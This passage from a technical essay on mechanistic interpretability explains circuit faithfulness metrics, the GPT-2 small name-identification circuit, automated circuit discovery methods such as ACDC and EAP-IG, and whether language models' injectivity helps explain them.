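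To test a circuit, researchers run the model on a clean prompt but make every edge outside the circuit carry its activation from a corrupted prompt. The input to a node v is then:

input(v) = Σ_u [ i_uv z_u + (1 − i_uv) z′_u ]

Here, z_u is the output of an earlier node u in this run, z′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt, and i_uv is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. The same test works for image models. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026), the corrupted inputs were photographs with the main object replaced with plausible background.

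Different tasks use different metrics, so Hanna and colleagues put the results on a common scale:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the circuit's result, b is the whole model's result on the clean prompt, and b′ is the whole model's result on the corrupted prompt, which is also the result of cutting every edge. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means that it does no better than cutting every edge. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that contain 1 to 2 per cent of the edges and score at least 0.85. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) used the same threshold.

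This score measures behavioural faithfulness. It has the same form as the normalised effect of a patch, so it can also exceed 1. In the earlier XOR example, a circuit that contains only h2 scores 2, because it leaves out the change in h1 that normally cancels part of h2's effect. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70M and 0.07 for another in a Gemma model. With lower thresholds for including components, the scores slowly and unevenly approached 1.

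### How GPT-2 small chooses between two names

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made the best-known attempt to explain a behaviour of a language model from beginning to end. They studied indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 small has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They generated such sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, the right name's score minus the wrong name's. Across 100,000 examples the difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name, which scored higher 99.3 per cent of the time.

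One way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does roughly this with 26 attention heads:

| Class | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
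| Induction heads | 4 | Send the same signal by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt, where it turns attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Replace the name movers if these are ablated |

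The numbers add up to 26, although the abstract of the conference version of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using path patching. They made the corrupted prompts by replacing the names with three unrelated ones. They first patched the direct path from each head to the output, which revealed the name movers and the negative name movers. At the end of the prompt, the name movers gave the right name 59 per cent of their attention on average. Wang and colleagues then used the weights to confirm that these heads copy what they attend to. They multiplied the residual stream at a name by a head's output-value matrix and converted the result into token scores. For all three name movers, that name was among the top five tokens in more than 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

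To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John", Wang and colleagues next patched the paths from earlier heads to the name movers' queries. They found four S-inhibition heads (S is the subject, John). Patching all four made the name movers attend more to "John". They then patched the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values and found the duplicate token and induction heads. From the induction heads, they traced the path back to the previous token heads.

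The S-inhibition heads could be passing on which name occurs twice or where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues tested this by patching in outputs from prompts where one or both of these signals pointed to the other name. The logit difference was 3.55 with the original signals. It fell to 1.77 when they reversed the name signal, to −0.99 when they reversed the position signal, and to −3.16 when they reversed both. The model therefore relies mainly on the position signal. The three-step description of the task does not mention this signal, so a researcher who tested only that description would have had little reason to look for it.

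Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They repeated the path patching on the ablated model and selected the eight heads with the largest direct effects that were not already in another class. They write that this cut-off was arbitrary and that the exact choice makes little difference to the results. Not all eight behave like name movers, and one mostly copies the wrong name.

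### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit C with its average over sentences that had the same template and three unrelated names. F(C) is the average logit difference that remains, and F(M) is the average logit difference of the whole model. They then defined three tests.

Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. The difference was 0.46, so the circuit kept 3.10 of the model's 3.56, or 87 per cent. However, a table in the paper's appendix implies a value of 2.62 for the intact circuit, which would be 74 per cent. Wang and colleagues divide by F(M) without subtracting a baseline, which should make little difference because there is no obvious reason why a model that gets only averages from sentences about other people would score either name higher.

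The explanation leaves out much more than the missing 13 per cent. Wang and colleagues do not explain what the 12 MLP layers do, and they left all of them intact in this test, so the circuit could use them. When they ablated every MLP layer after the first, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to −1.1. The averages also preserve any information shared by all sentences with a given template, such as that a name should come next. The circuit therefore explains why the model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John", but not why it predicts a name at all. Finally, the test keeps or ablates whole heads, so it doesn't check whether information travels between them along the connections that Wang and colleagues describe.

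A faithful circuit can also lack parts that the model uses. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and three less distinct heads. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the whole model's, so it would be the better explanation of the two if faithfulness were the only test.

Completeness is designed to detect such omissions. For every subset K of the circuit, removing K should have a similar effect on the circuit and on the whole model:

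|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small

If K contains the three name movers, the whole model still does well because the backup heads take over, but the 13-head circuit has no backup heads and does badly. The 26-head circuit passed this kind of test, but it has about 67 million subsets, and Wang and colleagues could try only some of them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. A search that added one head at a time to maximise the difference found subsets with differences of up to 3.09, which by coincidence is also 87 per cent of 3.56. The subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what was missing. The simple circuit did about equally badly in this search.

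Minimality requires every head to matter in at least some situation. For each head v, there should be a set K of other heads such that removing v as well makes a large difference:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| should be large

Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value, which is a low threshold. The two weakest backup heads lowered the difference from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after Wang and colleagues had removed the name movers and negative name movers.

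Wang and colleagues also tested the explanation on the whole model. If GPT-2 finds the answer by detecting repetition, repeating the right name should confuse it, so they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the one in which John gives something away. The model preferred the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. I find this more persuasive than the 87 per cent figure, because it tests the proposed mechanism without ablating anything. But Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit, and that they do not fully understand what the model does with them.

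### Automating the search

Finding this circuit took a great deal of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It works as follows:

1. The researcher chooses a task, pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold τ. The algorithm starts with the whole graph.
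2. Beginning at the output, it takes one incoming edge and replaces the activation on that edge with its corrupted value.
3. It measures how far the resulting predictions are from the whole model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If the divergence grows by less than τ, the algorithm removes the edge permanently.
4. It repeats this for all the node's other incoming edges and then moves to earlier nodes until it reaches the input.

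Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small must continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with 18 or a higher number. Other researchers had already found a circuit for this task by hand. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which were in the manual circuit. On the task with two names, it missed the negative name movers unless the threshold was very low.

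The results also depended on which values replaced the activations. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two small transformers that other researchers had built to run known algorithms, so the correct circuits were known in advance. ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly at any threshold when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it used corrupted activations.

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoided this by applying attribution patching to edges, a method known as EAP (edge attribution patching). It estimates how much corrupting the edge from u to v would increase a loss L:

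EAP score = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

Here, ∇_v L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input to v on the clean prompt. Scoring all edges takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and the researcher keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

These estimates can be poor. On a task about completing Python documentation, they explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the real patching effects. Yet Syed and colleagues found that EAP recovered circuits that researchers had identified by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Running EAP first and then ACDC on what remained worked better than EAP alone.

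EAP fails completely when the gradient is zero. Hanna and colleagues therefore borrowed a technique called integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted and the clean one. The score in their method, EAP-IG, is:

EAP-IG score = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_k ∇_v L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

Here, x and x′ are the vectors for the clean and corrupted prompts, and m is the number of steps, usually 5. Unlike EAP, the method can also use the KL divergence as its loss. With EAP, every gradient would be zero, because the divergence from the model's own predictions is at its minimum on the clean prompt.

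A small example shows how these methods can differ. Suppose two heads, a and b, each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the model's output is y = min(1, a + b). Either head alone can produce the right answer.

- Patching each head separately has no effect, so a researcher would discard both, and the resulting circuit would output 0.
- ACDC removes whichever head it tests first. The model then needs the other, so ACDC keeps that one.
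- EAP gives both heads a score of 0, because a small change in either makes no difference while a + b is 2.
- With five steps, EAP-IG gives both a score of 0.4. If the heads' outputs rise evenly along the way, a + b is below 1 at two of the five steps, and the gradient is zero at the other three.

EAP-IG is the only one of these methods that finds both heads. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, although circuits based on real patching were sometimes more faithful still. Both EAP and EAP-IG circuits shared many components with manually found ones, but circuits with similar overlap were not always similarly faithful. Manual circuits are also an uncertain standard. The one for the two names has 1,041 edges, and Conmy and colleagues warn that manual circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

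Newer benchmarks are meant to make such comparisons more systematic. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, a version of EAP-IG performed best on average on the 2025 benchmark MIB, and other gradient-based methods were competitive. InterpBench, introduced in 2024, is a collection of partly synthetic transformers with known circuits, so researchers do not have to rely on circuits found by hand.

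### Scores that change with the test

Most of these comparisons rely on faithfulness scores. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), Miller and colleagues examined three published circuits, including the one for the two names, and found that small, seemingly reasonable changes in method often changed the scores significantly. According to Lasy and colleagues' summary of the results, the scores depend on whether researchers ablate nodes or edges, which replacement values they use, which token positions they include, and whether they put corrupted activations into a clean run or clean activations into a corrupted run.

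Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much a circuit's accuracy depends on whether the test keeps nodes or edges. Suppose an algorithm selects a single edge from a head to one later layer. An edge-level test keeps only that edge, while a source-level test keeps everything the head sends to any later node. Most studies use something like the source-level test, so the accuracy they report can depend on connections that the algorithm rejected. In the experiments of Bayat Makou and colleagues, source-level testing raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

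Bayat Makou and colleagues cite 2024 work by Shi and colleagues and by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso for the finding that many published circuits fail stricter tests that require both sufficiency and necessity. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also showed that the circuit for the two names fails systematically on some ordinary inputs. Averaging over many prompts can hide these failures.

Researchers also use the scores to choose between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness identifies the better of two circuits of the same size. They started with published circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models and known circuits for ten tasks from InterpBench. They then made competing circuits by replacing anywhere from one component to 75 per cent of a circuit with other parts of the model.

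For each circuit, they calculated a faithfulness score on 100 prompts, based on the KL divergence from the whole model's predictions. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the whole model, or for Greater-Than how often it gave a correct one. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on these new prompts. The following are the percentages of misranked pairs among the rivals, depending on what replaced the activations outside the circuit when they calculated faithfulness:

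| Task | Activations from another prompt | Average activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Greater-Than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Python documentation | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronyms | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

The rates for averages and zeros are higher partly because Geng and colleagues always used activations from another prompt when they compared the answers, so the two tests were mismatched. When both tests used such activations, the circuits that wrongly scored higher on faithfulness matched the answers on only 1.2 to 4.0 percentage points fewer prompts on average. Some disagreement is also expected because a circuit can have slightly more accurate probabilities but give slightly fewer matching answers.

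But the problem is larger for the circuits that researchers would choose between in practice. Scores misranked 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs of circuits produced by ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and a fourth method for the four pretrained-model tasks, even when the scores were calculated with activations from another prompt. On one InterpBench task, scores calculated with zeros were higher for another circuit than for the known one in 71.7 per cent of pairs, and these other circuits gave the right answer 61 percentage points less often on average. A high score is therefore not good evidence that a circuit is close to the true mechanism.

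Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to "context distortion". Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the remaining components, so a circuit can score well because it works well with the replacements. Restoring selected signals from the intact model corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 cases. They had chosen these cases from misrankings that persisted, so the result shows that context distortion contributes to misranking but not what share of all misrankings it causes.

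### When circuits for the same behaviour disagree

If a behaviour has one mechanism, we might expect every good search to find the same circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C", and has to predict "D". They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each token occurs in the training data, and added a control condition that sampled tokens by frequency. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

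The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were systematically larger, but these differences are weak evidence that the models copy rare and common tokens in different ways. Edges found for only one band also improved performance on the others, and in every model with more than 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues call such misleading differences phantom specialisation, and found a similar pattern in a smaller test of subject–verb agreement.

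Their tests can detect real differences. They trained small transformers on a task in which the model must copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. In six models, direct ablations first confirmed that the two rules used different components. ACDC then found different circuits, which also differed in what they could do. The negative result for word frequency is limited because the experiments could have missed a small advantage, of about 1 to 3 percentage points, and did not examine single token positions or features within a component.

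Lasy and colleagues studied a model that had memorised some of its training text. They found that a circuit that starts a memorised passage can also continue it, but a circuit that only continues the passage cannot start it. Testing each circuit on the other's task is therefore more informative than counting the edges they share.

One possible explanation for disagreement between circuits is that the method has failed. Conmy and colleagues found that in one experiment, ACDC's result depended on the order in which it tested edges. Other methods they tested could fit circuits even to networks without the trained ability, which suggests that these methods can find circuits that don't exist. Gradient scores are also unstable. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues that found high variance across inputs.

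Alternatively, the circuits may be different partial descriptions of one mechanism. In the example with y = min(1, a + b), a circuit containing only a and a circuit containing only b share no components. Both are perfectly faithful, and both heads contribute to the output, so it would be wrong to call either one "the" circuit. Work that lists every possible explanation of small networks has also found that several can pass the usual tests.

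Which explanation is right depends on whether the circuits also behave alike. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' experiments, the circuits mostly did, so the copying mechanism seems stable even though ACDC's choice of edges is partly arbitrary. In Geng and colleagues' misranked pairs, one circuit did worse on new prompts, so the method's choice was poor whether or not the two circuits overlapped.

Controls can show that a circuit contains something important without showing that most of its edges are necessary. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a program on twelve behaviours of GPT-2 small to remove edges while preserving faithfulness, then applied it to new behaviours. On a simple logic task, it returned a circuit with 1,175 edges and a score of 0.826, where 1 is a perfect match. Removing these edges from the model destroyed the behaviour, and a random circuit of the same size did not reproduce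 it. The circuit also contained all five components that earlier researchers had identified. Yet after a little training on the task, the program found a circuit with only 290 edges and a higher score of 0.920.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating a search and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs. This works well if the runs share a core of edges, as they did in these experiments. But if ACDC tested a and b in random order, each head would appear in about half the runs, and this rule could discard both. To discover that the model uses two interchangeable heads, a researcher would have to compare the circuit with the whole model after removing one of them, as the completeness test requires.

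## Whether a network must be invertible to be explained

Researchers who search for circuits already know which prompt they gave the model, so they don't have to infer it from the activations. Eckert, Haider and colleagues, however, argue in *Invertibility of ReLU-Layers* (2024) that if a model is invertible, one can trace each prediction back to its inputs and so work out how the model reached its decision.

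The XOR network is among the easiest networks to explain, even though it is not invertible. Its hidden activations are (1,0) for both of the input pairs (0,1) and (1,0), so nobody can tell from them which of the two inputs was 1.

### Three meanings of "invertible"

A function is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same result, and invertible if one can recover the input from the result. People who call a network invertible may be making any of three claims:

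- **Distinct inputs get distinct states.** No two inputs that the network could actually receive produce the same activations. For a language model, these inputs are the token sequences up to some maximum length, so there are finitely many of them.
- **Each layer is invertible on its whole vector space.** This includes vectors that no input ever produces.
- **The translation into concepts is invertible.** Researchers can turn a description in terms of concepts back into exactly the activations it describes.

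A network can satisfy one of these claims but not another. The function max(0, z) sends every negative number to 0, so it is not invertible on all numbers, but it is injective if its only inputs are 1, 2 and 3. The softmax function at the end of a language model is also not invertible, because adding 5 to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. But Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) argue in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that two different prompts still have zero probability of producing exactly the same output probabilities. A translation into concepts can be invertible even if the network's layers discard information, because researchers add the translation to the network.

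### Recovering images from activations

In 2015, Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed images from an image network's activations by searching for an image whose activations matched those of the original. This method, called feature inversion, shows what kind of image is compatible with a layer's activations, but many images may be compatible with the same activations.

A classifier can work well without discarding irrelevant detail layer by layer. A 2018 network called i-RevNet classifies the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, and discards no information before its final projection onto the classes.

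Engineers can make a layer invertible by splitting its input vector into two parts, a and b, and changing only one of them:

(a, b) → (a, b + F(a))

We can undo this step by calculating F(a) again and subtracting it. If a = 2, b = 3 and F(a) = max(0, a), the layer gives (2, 5), and subtracting 2 from 5 recovers b. This works for any function F, even one that is not invertible. F can be a large and poorly understood network. Being able to run the layer backwards does not explain F, because the inverse also contains F.

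### Why different prompts almost never collide

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, October 2025) presents a proof that different prompts almost never end up with the same activations in a standard transformer that predicts the next token. The result is not obvious, because engineers don't usually design language models to be invertible. Attention averages information from many positions, and the rescaling steps remove some information about the size of a vector.

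The theorem is about r(s; θ), the final activation vector at the last token of prompt s in a model with weights θ. It assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, initial weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution such as the normal, and a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. It also assumes that every part of the model is a real-analytic function, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, but max(0, z) is not, because it has a corner at 0.

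A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, such as a curve in a plane. The proof uses this fact as follows:

1. Take two different prompts, s and s′, and define h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖². The prompts collide exactly when h(θ) = 0. Since the model is a real-analytic function of its weights, so is h.
2. Find one choice of weights for which the prompts do not collide, so that h is not zero everywhere. If the prompts differ at the last position, the network can simply pass on the last token's vector and position. If they differ earlier, an attention head can look at the first difference and copy that token.
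3. It follows that the weights for which these two prompts collide have no volume. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights for which any pair collides have no volume either, and random initial weights have zero probability of being among them.
4. A step of gradient descent can move and stretch a region of possible weights, but it cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set without any. The probability of a collision therefore remains zero throughout training.

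The XOR network illustrates both the theorem and the need for its assumptions. The inputs (0,1) and (1,0) collide only because h1 gives x1 and x2 exactly the same weight, which random initialisation would almost never produce. However, if both biases were close to −10, both hidden units would be 0 on all four inputs. Because max(0, z) is flat below 0, small changes to the weights would not separate the inputs, so collisions would occur throughout a region of possible weights. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 modern language models and found that all use smooth functions that meet the theorem's requirement.

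The theorem describes an idealised model whose weights can be any real numbers. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends it to the last-token activations at every layer, but points out that weights in a computer lie on a finite grid. The proof also doesn't cover low-precision training or common techniques such as clipping large gradients. And an engineer can deliberately create a collision by giving two tokens the same starting vector.

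### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and Python code, and compared the last-token activations of every pair, about 5 billion pairs. None collided in any model or layer they tested. In the first layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and two smaller models, the closest pairs were between 0.001 and 0.029 apart, compared with a collision threshold of 0.000001. Distances were larger in later layers. The closest final states they inspected came from almost identical prompts, such as two copies of the same code with different numbers of blank lines at the end.

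In a second search, they took the ten prompts whose activations were closest together, added every possible next token to each, and compared the resulting activations. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model and again no collisions. This number fits Gemma 3 1B if they compared only continuations of the same prompt, since its vocabulary gives over 34 billion pairs of tokens for each prompt. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 would give only about 13 billion pairs for all ten prompts. The searches covered a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, so the case for injectivity rests mostly on the proof.

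Whether prompts stay distinct in practice also depends on how far apart their activations are. Von Strauss proves that if the smallest distance between any two activations is m, no two can collide as long as each moves by less than m/2. Rounding each of an activation's d numbers to the nearest multiple of δ moves the activation by at most √d · δ/2, so rounding causes no collisions if δ is less than m/√d. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 numbers in each activation, this limit is m/64.

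Von Strauss rounded the activations of the instruction-tuned version of this model to 8 bits and still found no collisions among the sampled prompts. Rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs, mainly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they stored the weights of several models in 4 bits, but this is a different test because rounding the weights changes the function that the model computes, whereas rounding the activations directly merges nearby states.

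### Recovering the exact prompt

The theorem guarantees that only one prompt could have produced a given state, but doesn't say how to find it. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, finds the prompt from the activations at every token position in one layer. It relies on the fact that the state at a position depends only on the tokens up to that position:

1. Run the model on one candidate for the first token after another until the resulting state matches the recorded one.
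2. Keep this token and try candidates for the second token in the same way.
3. Continue until the last position.

SIPIT needs at most T × V tests to recover a prompt of T tokens, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is at most one million tests, even though there are about 10^94 possible prompts. SIPIT uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from GPT-2 small's activations in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour.

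SIPIT would not work with only the activations at the last position, because that vector depends on all the tokens at once and SIPIT has to check them one by one. The theorem implies that the vector still identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery of the prompt from it to future work.

The search method can also make a unique answer hard to find. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (July 2026), Słowikowski and Majewski studied a different way of recovering prompts from GPT-2 small. At each position, they replaced the token with an arbitrary vector and gradually adjusted it until the model's final activations came close to the recorded ones. They looked for a real token near the result only after this adjustment.

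The method recovered 66.9 per cent of ten-token prompts exactly with 1,000 adjustment steps and up to 2,000 candidate tokens, and 97.5 per cent with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. The paper's abstract attributes the improvement to the wider choice of candidates, but doubling the steps alone raised the figure to about 84 per cent. On a shared set of 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered every prompt and was at least 27 times faster.

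Most of the failures involved common words such as "the", "and" and "of". Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to these words being in a crowded region of embedding space, where a small error leads to the wrong neighbour. The activations still distinguished the words, and feeding a wrong token back into the model produced a clear mismatch, so the information had not been lost even though it was not extracted correctly.

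Hu and colleagues show a similar gap between theory and practice in recovering a model's instruction from its outputs. They instructed a model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it write sequences of numbers. In theory, no other instruction fits the model's output probabilities as well as the original. Their search identified the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, but the instructions it found only approximated the original.

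### Does an explanation require inversion?

Eckert and colleagues do not claim that only invertible networks can be explained, but their reasoning suggests an argument for this conclusion:

1. To explain an output, one must trace it back to the input that caused it.
2. One can trace an output back to its input only if no step sends different inputs to the same result.
3. Therefore, one can explain a network only if all its steps are injective.

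Tracing an output back to its input can mean two things, and neither makes both premises of the argument true. If it means working out what the input was, injectivity is necessary, but an explanation rarely needs this because the researcher already has the input. If it means finding out which properties of the input affected the output and by what steps, an explanation does need this, but injectivity is not necessary because researchers can run the network forwards, change inputs or activations, and observe the effects.

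The XOR network is a counterexample to the conclusion. Its output for (0,1) is 1 because h1 counts one active input and h2 stays at zero. No later step depends on which input was active, so the explanation doesn't need this information. The requirement would be even less reasonable for a classifier's final output, because a classifier has to give thousands of different photographs the label "cat". An explanation should include the reason they all get the same label.

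We can also make the XOR network's hidden layer injective by changing the weight on x2 from 1 to 1.01 in both hidden units:

| Input | Original hidden state | Altered hidden state | Altered output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0,1) | (1, 0) | (1.01, 0.01) | 0.99 |
| (1,0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1,1) | (2, 1) | (2.01, 1.01) | −0.01 |

All four hidden states now differ from one another, so one could recover the input from any of them. But the explanation is still the same to a good approximation. If a network had to be injective to be explained, changing two weights by 1 per cent would have made this network explicable when it wasn't before.

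The change even makes a false explanation harder to reject. The account that adds x1(1 − x2) and x2(1 − x1) fails on the original network only because the hidden layer merges (0,1) and (1,0). In the altered network, a lookup table could translate every hidden state into the values this account predicts. This is why injectivity is also a premise of a theorem about how easily a flexible enough translation can match an algorithm to a network.

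Invertibility is not enough for an explanation either. A cipher turns different messages into different ciphertexts, and anyone with the key can recover the message, but the ciphertext looks meaningless to everyone else. Suppose a layer encrypted its input and later layers computed the answer from the encrypted values. Decrypting the activations would recover the prompt, which we already had, but would not show how the later layers use the encrypted values. SIPIT has the same limitation because it finds a prompt by running the model and comparing activations, without identifying what any activation represents.

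Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem also applies to a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing, so injectivity cannot explain what a model has learned. Von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 model and repeatedly measured how far apart it kept the prompts hardest to distinguish. The distance stayed close to 0.2 times the average length of the activation vectors throughout training, so this measure of injectivity reflected none of what the model learned.

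### What invertibility contributes

Nikolaou and colleagues make the more modest claim that when a probe fails on a transformer's activations, the reason is not that the information is missing. For example, if the model meets the theorem's assumptions, the first word of a prompt must still affect the activations in a late layer, though possibly in a form that the probe cannot read. Without knowing this, a researcher whose probe cannot find the word there might conclude that the information had been lost.

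A linear probe cannot recover x1 from the hidden layer of the original XOR network, because (0,1) and (1,0) have the same state. It also fails on the altered network, where the states for (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) lie on a straight line in that order. Along that line x1 is 1, 0 and 1, and a single linear boundary cannot separate the middle point from both of the others. A more flexible probe could recover x1 from the altered network, since every state is different.

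But injectivity makes success with a flexible probe less impressive. Hewitt and Liang warn that a powerful enough probe can learn any task from a representation that preserves the whole input, as every injective model's representations do. Injectivity also doesn't show that later layers use the information a probe can read.

There is a stronger case for making the translation into concepts invertible. In 2020, Esser, Rombach and Ommer, in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, trained such a translation for existing image networks without changing the networks themselves. Their translator T turns a layer's activations z into several groups of numbers, which they call factors:

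T(z) = (z̃_0, z̃_1, …, z̃_K)

Each factor from z̃_1 to z̃_K represents one concept, such as which digit an image shows or what colour it is. The factor z̃_0 contains everything those concepts don't cover. To train T on a concept, the researchers use pairs of images that share it, such as two images of the same digit. The relevant factor must be similar for both images, and the other factors must be statistically independent.

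To test a concept, they change its factor, keep the others fixed, convert the result back to activations with T⁻¹, and run the rest of the network from there. Because T has an inverse, every edited description corresponds to exactly one activation vector. The yes-or-no description of h1 in the XOR network doesn't determine the activation, because "yes" could mean either 1 or 2.

Esser and colleagues applied their method to a network that classified coloured digits with about 97 per cent accuracy. Changing the digit factor often changed the network's prediction, while changing the colour factor had little effect. This is evidence about what the network uses, because the researchers intervened on its activations.

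An invertible translation can still leave much unexplained. In this experiment, T assigned 22 of the 64 dimensions to the digit, 11 to colour and the other 31 to the leftover factor. T could assign all 64 to the leftover factor and still be invertible, but it would explain nothing. An exact inverse also does not guarantee that an edit changes only one concept. In another experiment, which used no training pairs to define the concepts, Esser and colleagues found a direction for adding beards to pictures of faces. Moving along it often changed the person's apparent gender as well, because beards and gender were strongly correlated in the data.

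Edits do not always need a full inverse. The purpose of the leftover factor in T is to preserve what the researcher has not described, and simpler edits can also do this, such as swapping the "spider" and "ant" directions in a language model.

### What a network ignores

When a layer merges different inputs, the merging is informative. In the original XOR network, the hidden layer has the same activations whichever of the two inputs is the only 1. The output layer then merges the states for zero ones and two ones, leaving only whether the number of ones is odd. These two facts are a large part of the explanation, and an invertible network would not have revealed them in this way.

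Rombach, Esser and Ommer, in *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020), used this idea to study image networks. If a layer ignores some differences between images, many images will fit the same activations, so a single reconstruction can mislead. Their method generates a range of likely images instead:

1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code z̄ and reconstructs the image from it. The code should contain everything needed for the reconstruction, including details that the network under study ignores.
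2. Train an invertible network t that uses the studied network's activations z to extract the remaining information from the code, v = t(z̄ | z).
3. Keep z fixed, choose random values of v, calculate z̄ = t⁻¹(v | z) for each, and turn the resulting codes into images.

The layer preserves the properties that stay the same across the images and discards those that vary. For FaceNet, a face-recognition network, the images varied more in deeper layers. The person's pose changed, as one would hope, since people can face in different directions. But glasses remained visible at every layer, which suggests that FaceNet treats them as part of a person's identity.

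Rombach and colleagues tested this by editing images and measuring how far FaceNet's final activations moved. Replacing the factor for glasses moved them by 1.00 on average, compared with 0.80 to 0.87 for hair colour, beard, age and smile. Only gender had a larger effect, at 1.06. FaceNet may therefore fail to recognise people who put on glasses. SIPIT could not have revealed this weakness, because recovering a photograph exactly would not show which of its details most affect the activations.

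The information a network discards can also change during training. Rombach and colleagues tracked a classifier of coloured digits as it trained and found that it was sensitive to the colours of the digit and the background at first, but later responded mainly to the digit itself. Its accuracy rose as this happened.

These methods depend on what the autoencoder and the invertible network learn about typical images, so they show which differences a layer mostly ignores, not which images have exactly the same activations. Knowing what a layer mostly ignores is often more useful for explanation. The altered XOR network, for example, has four hidden states and four outputs, so no two inputs merge exactly. Rounding the hidden activations to one decimal place restores the original three states and the exact outputs 0, 1, 1 and 0, which shows that the information that made the hidden layer injective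 contributed only small errors.

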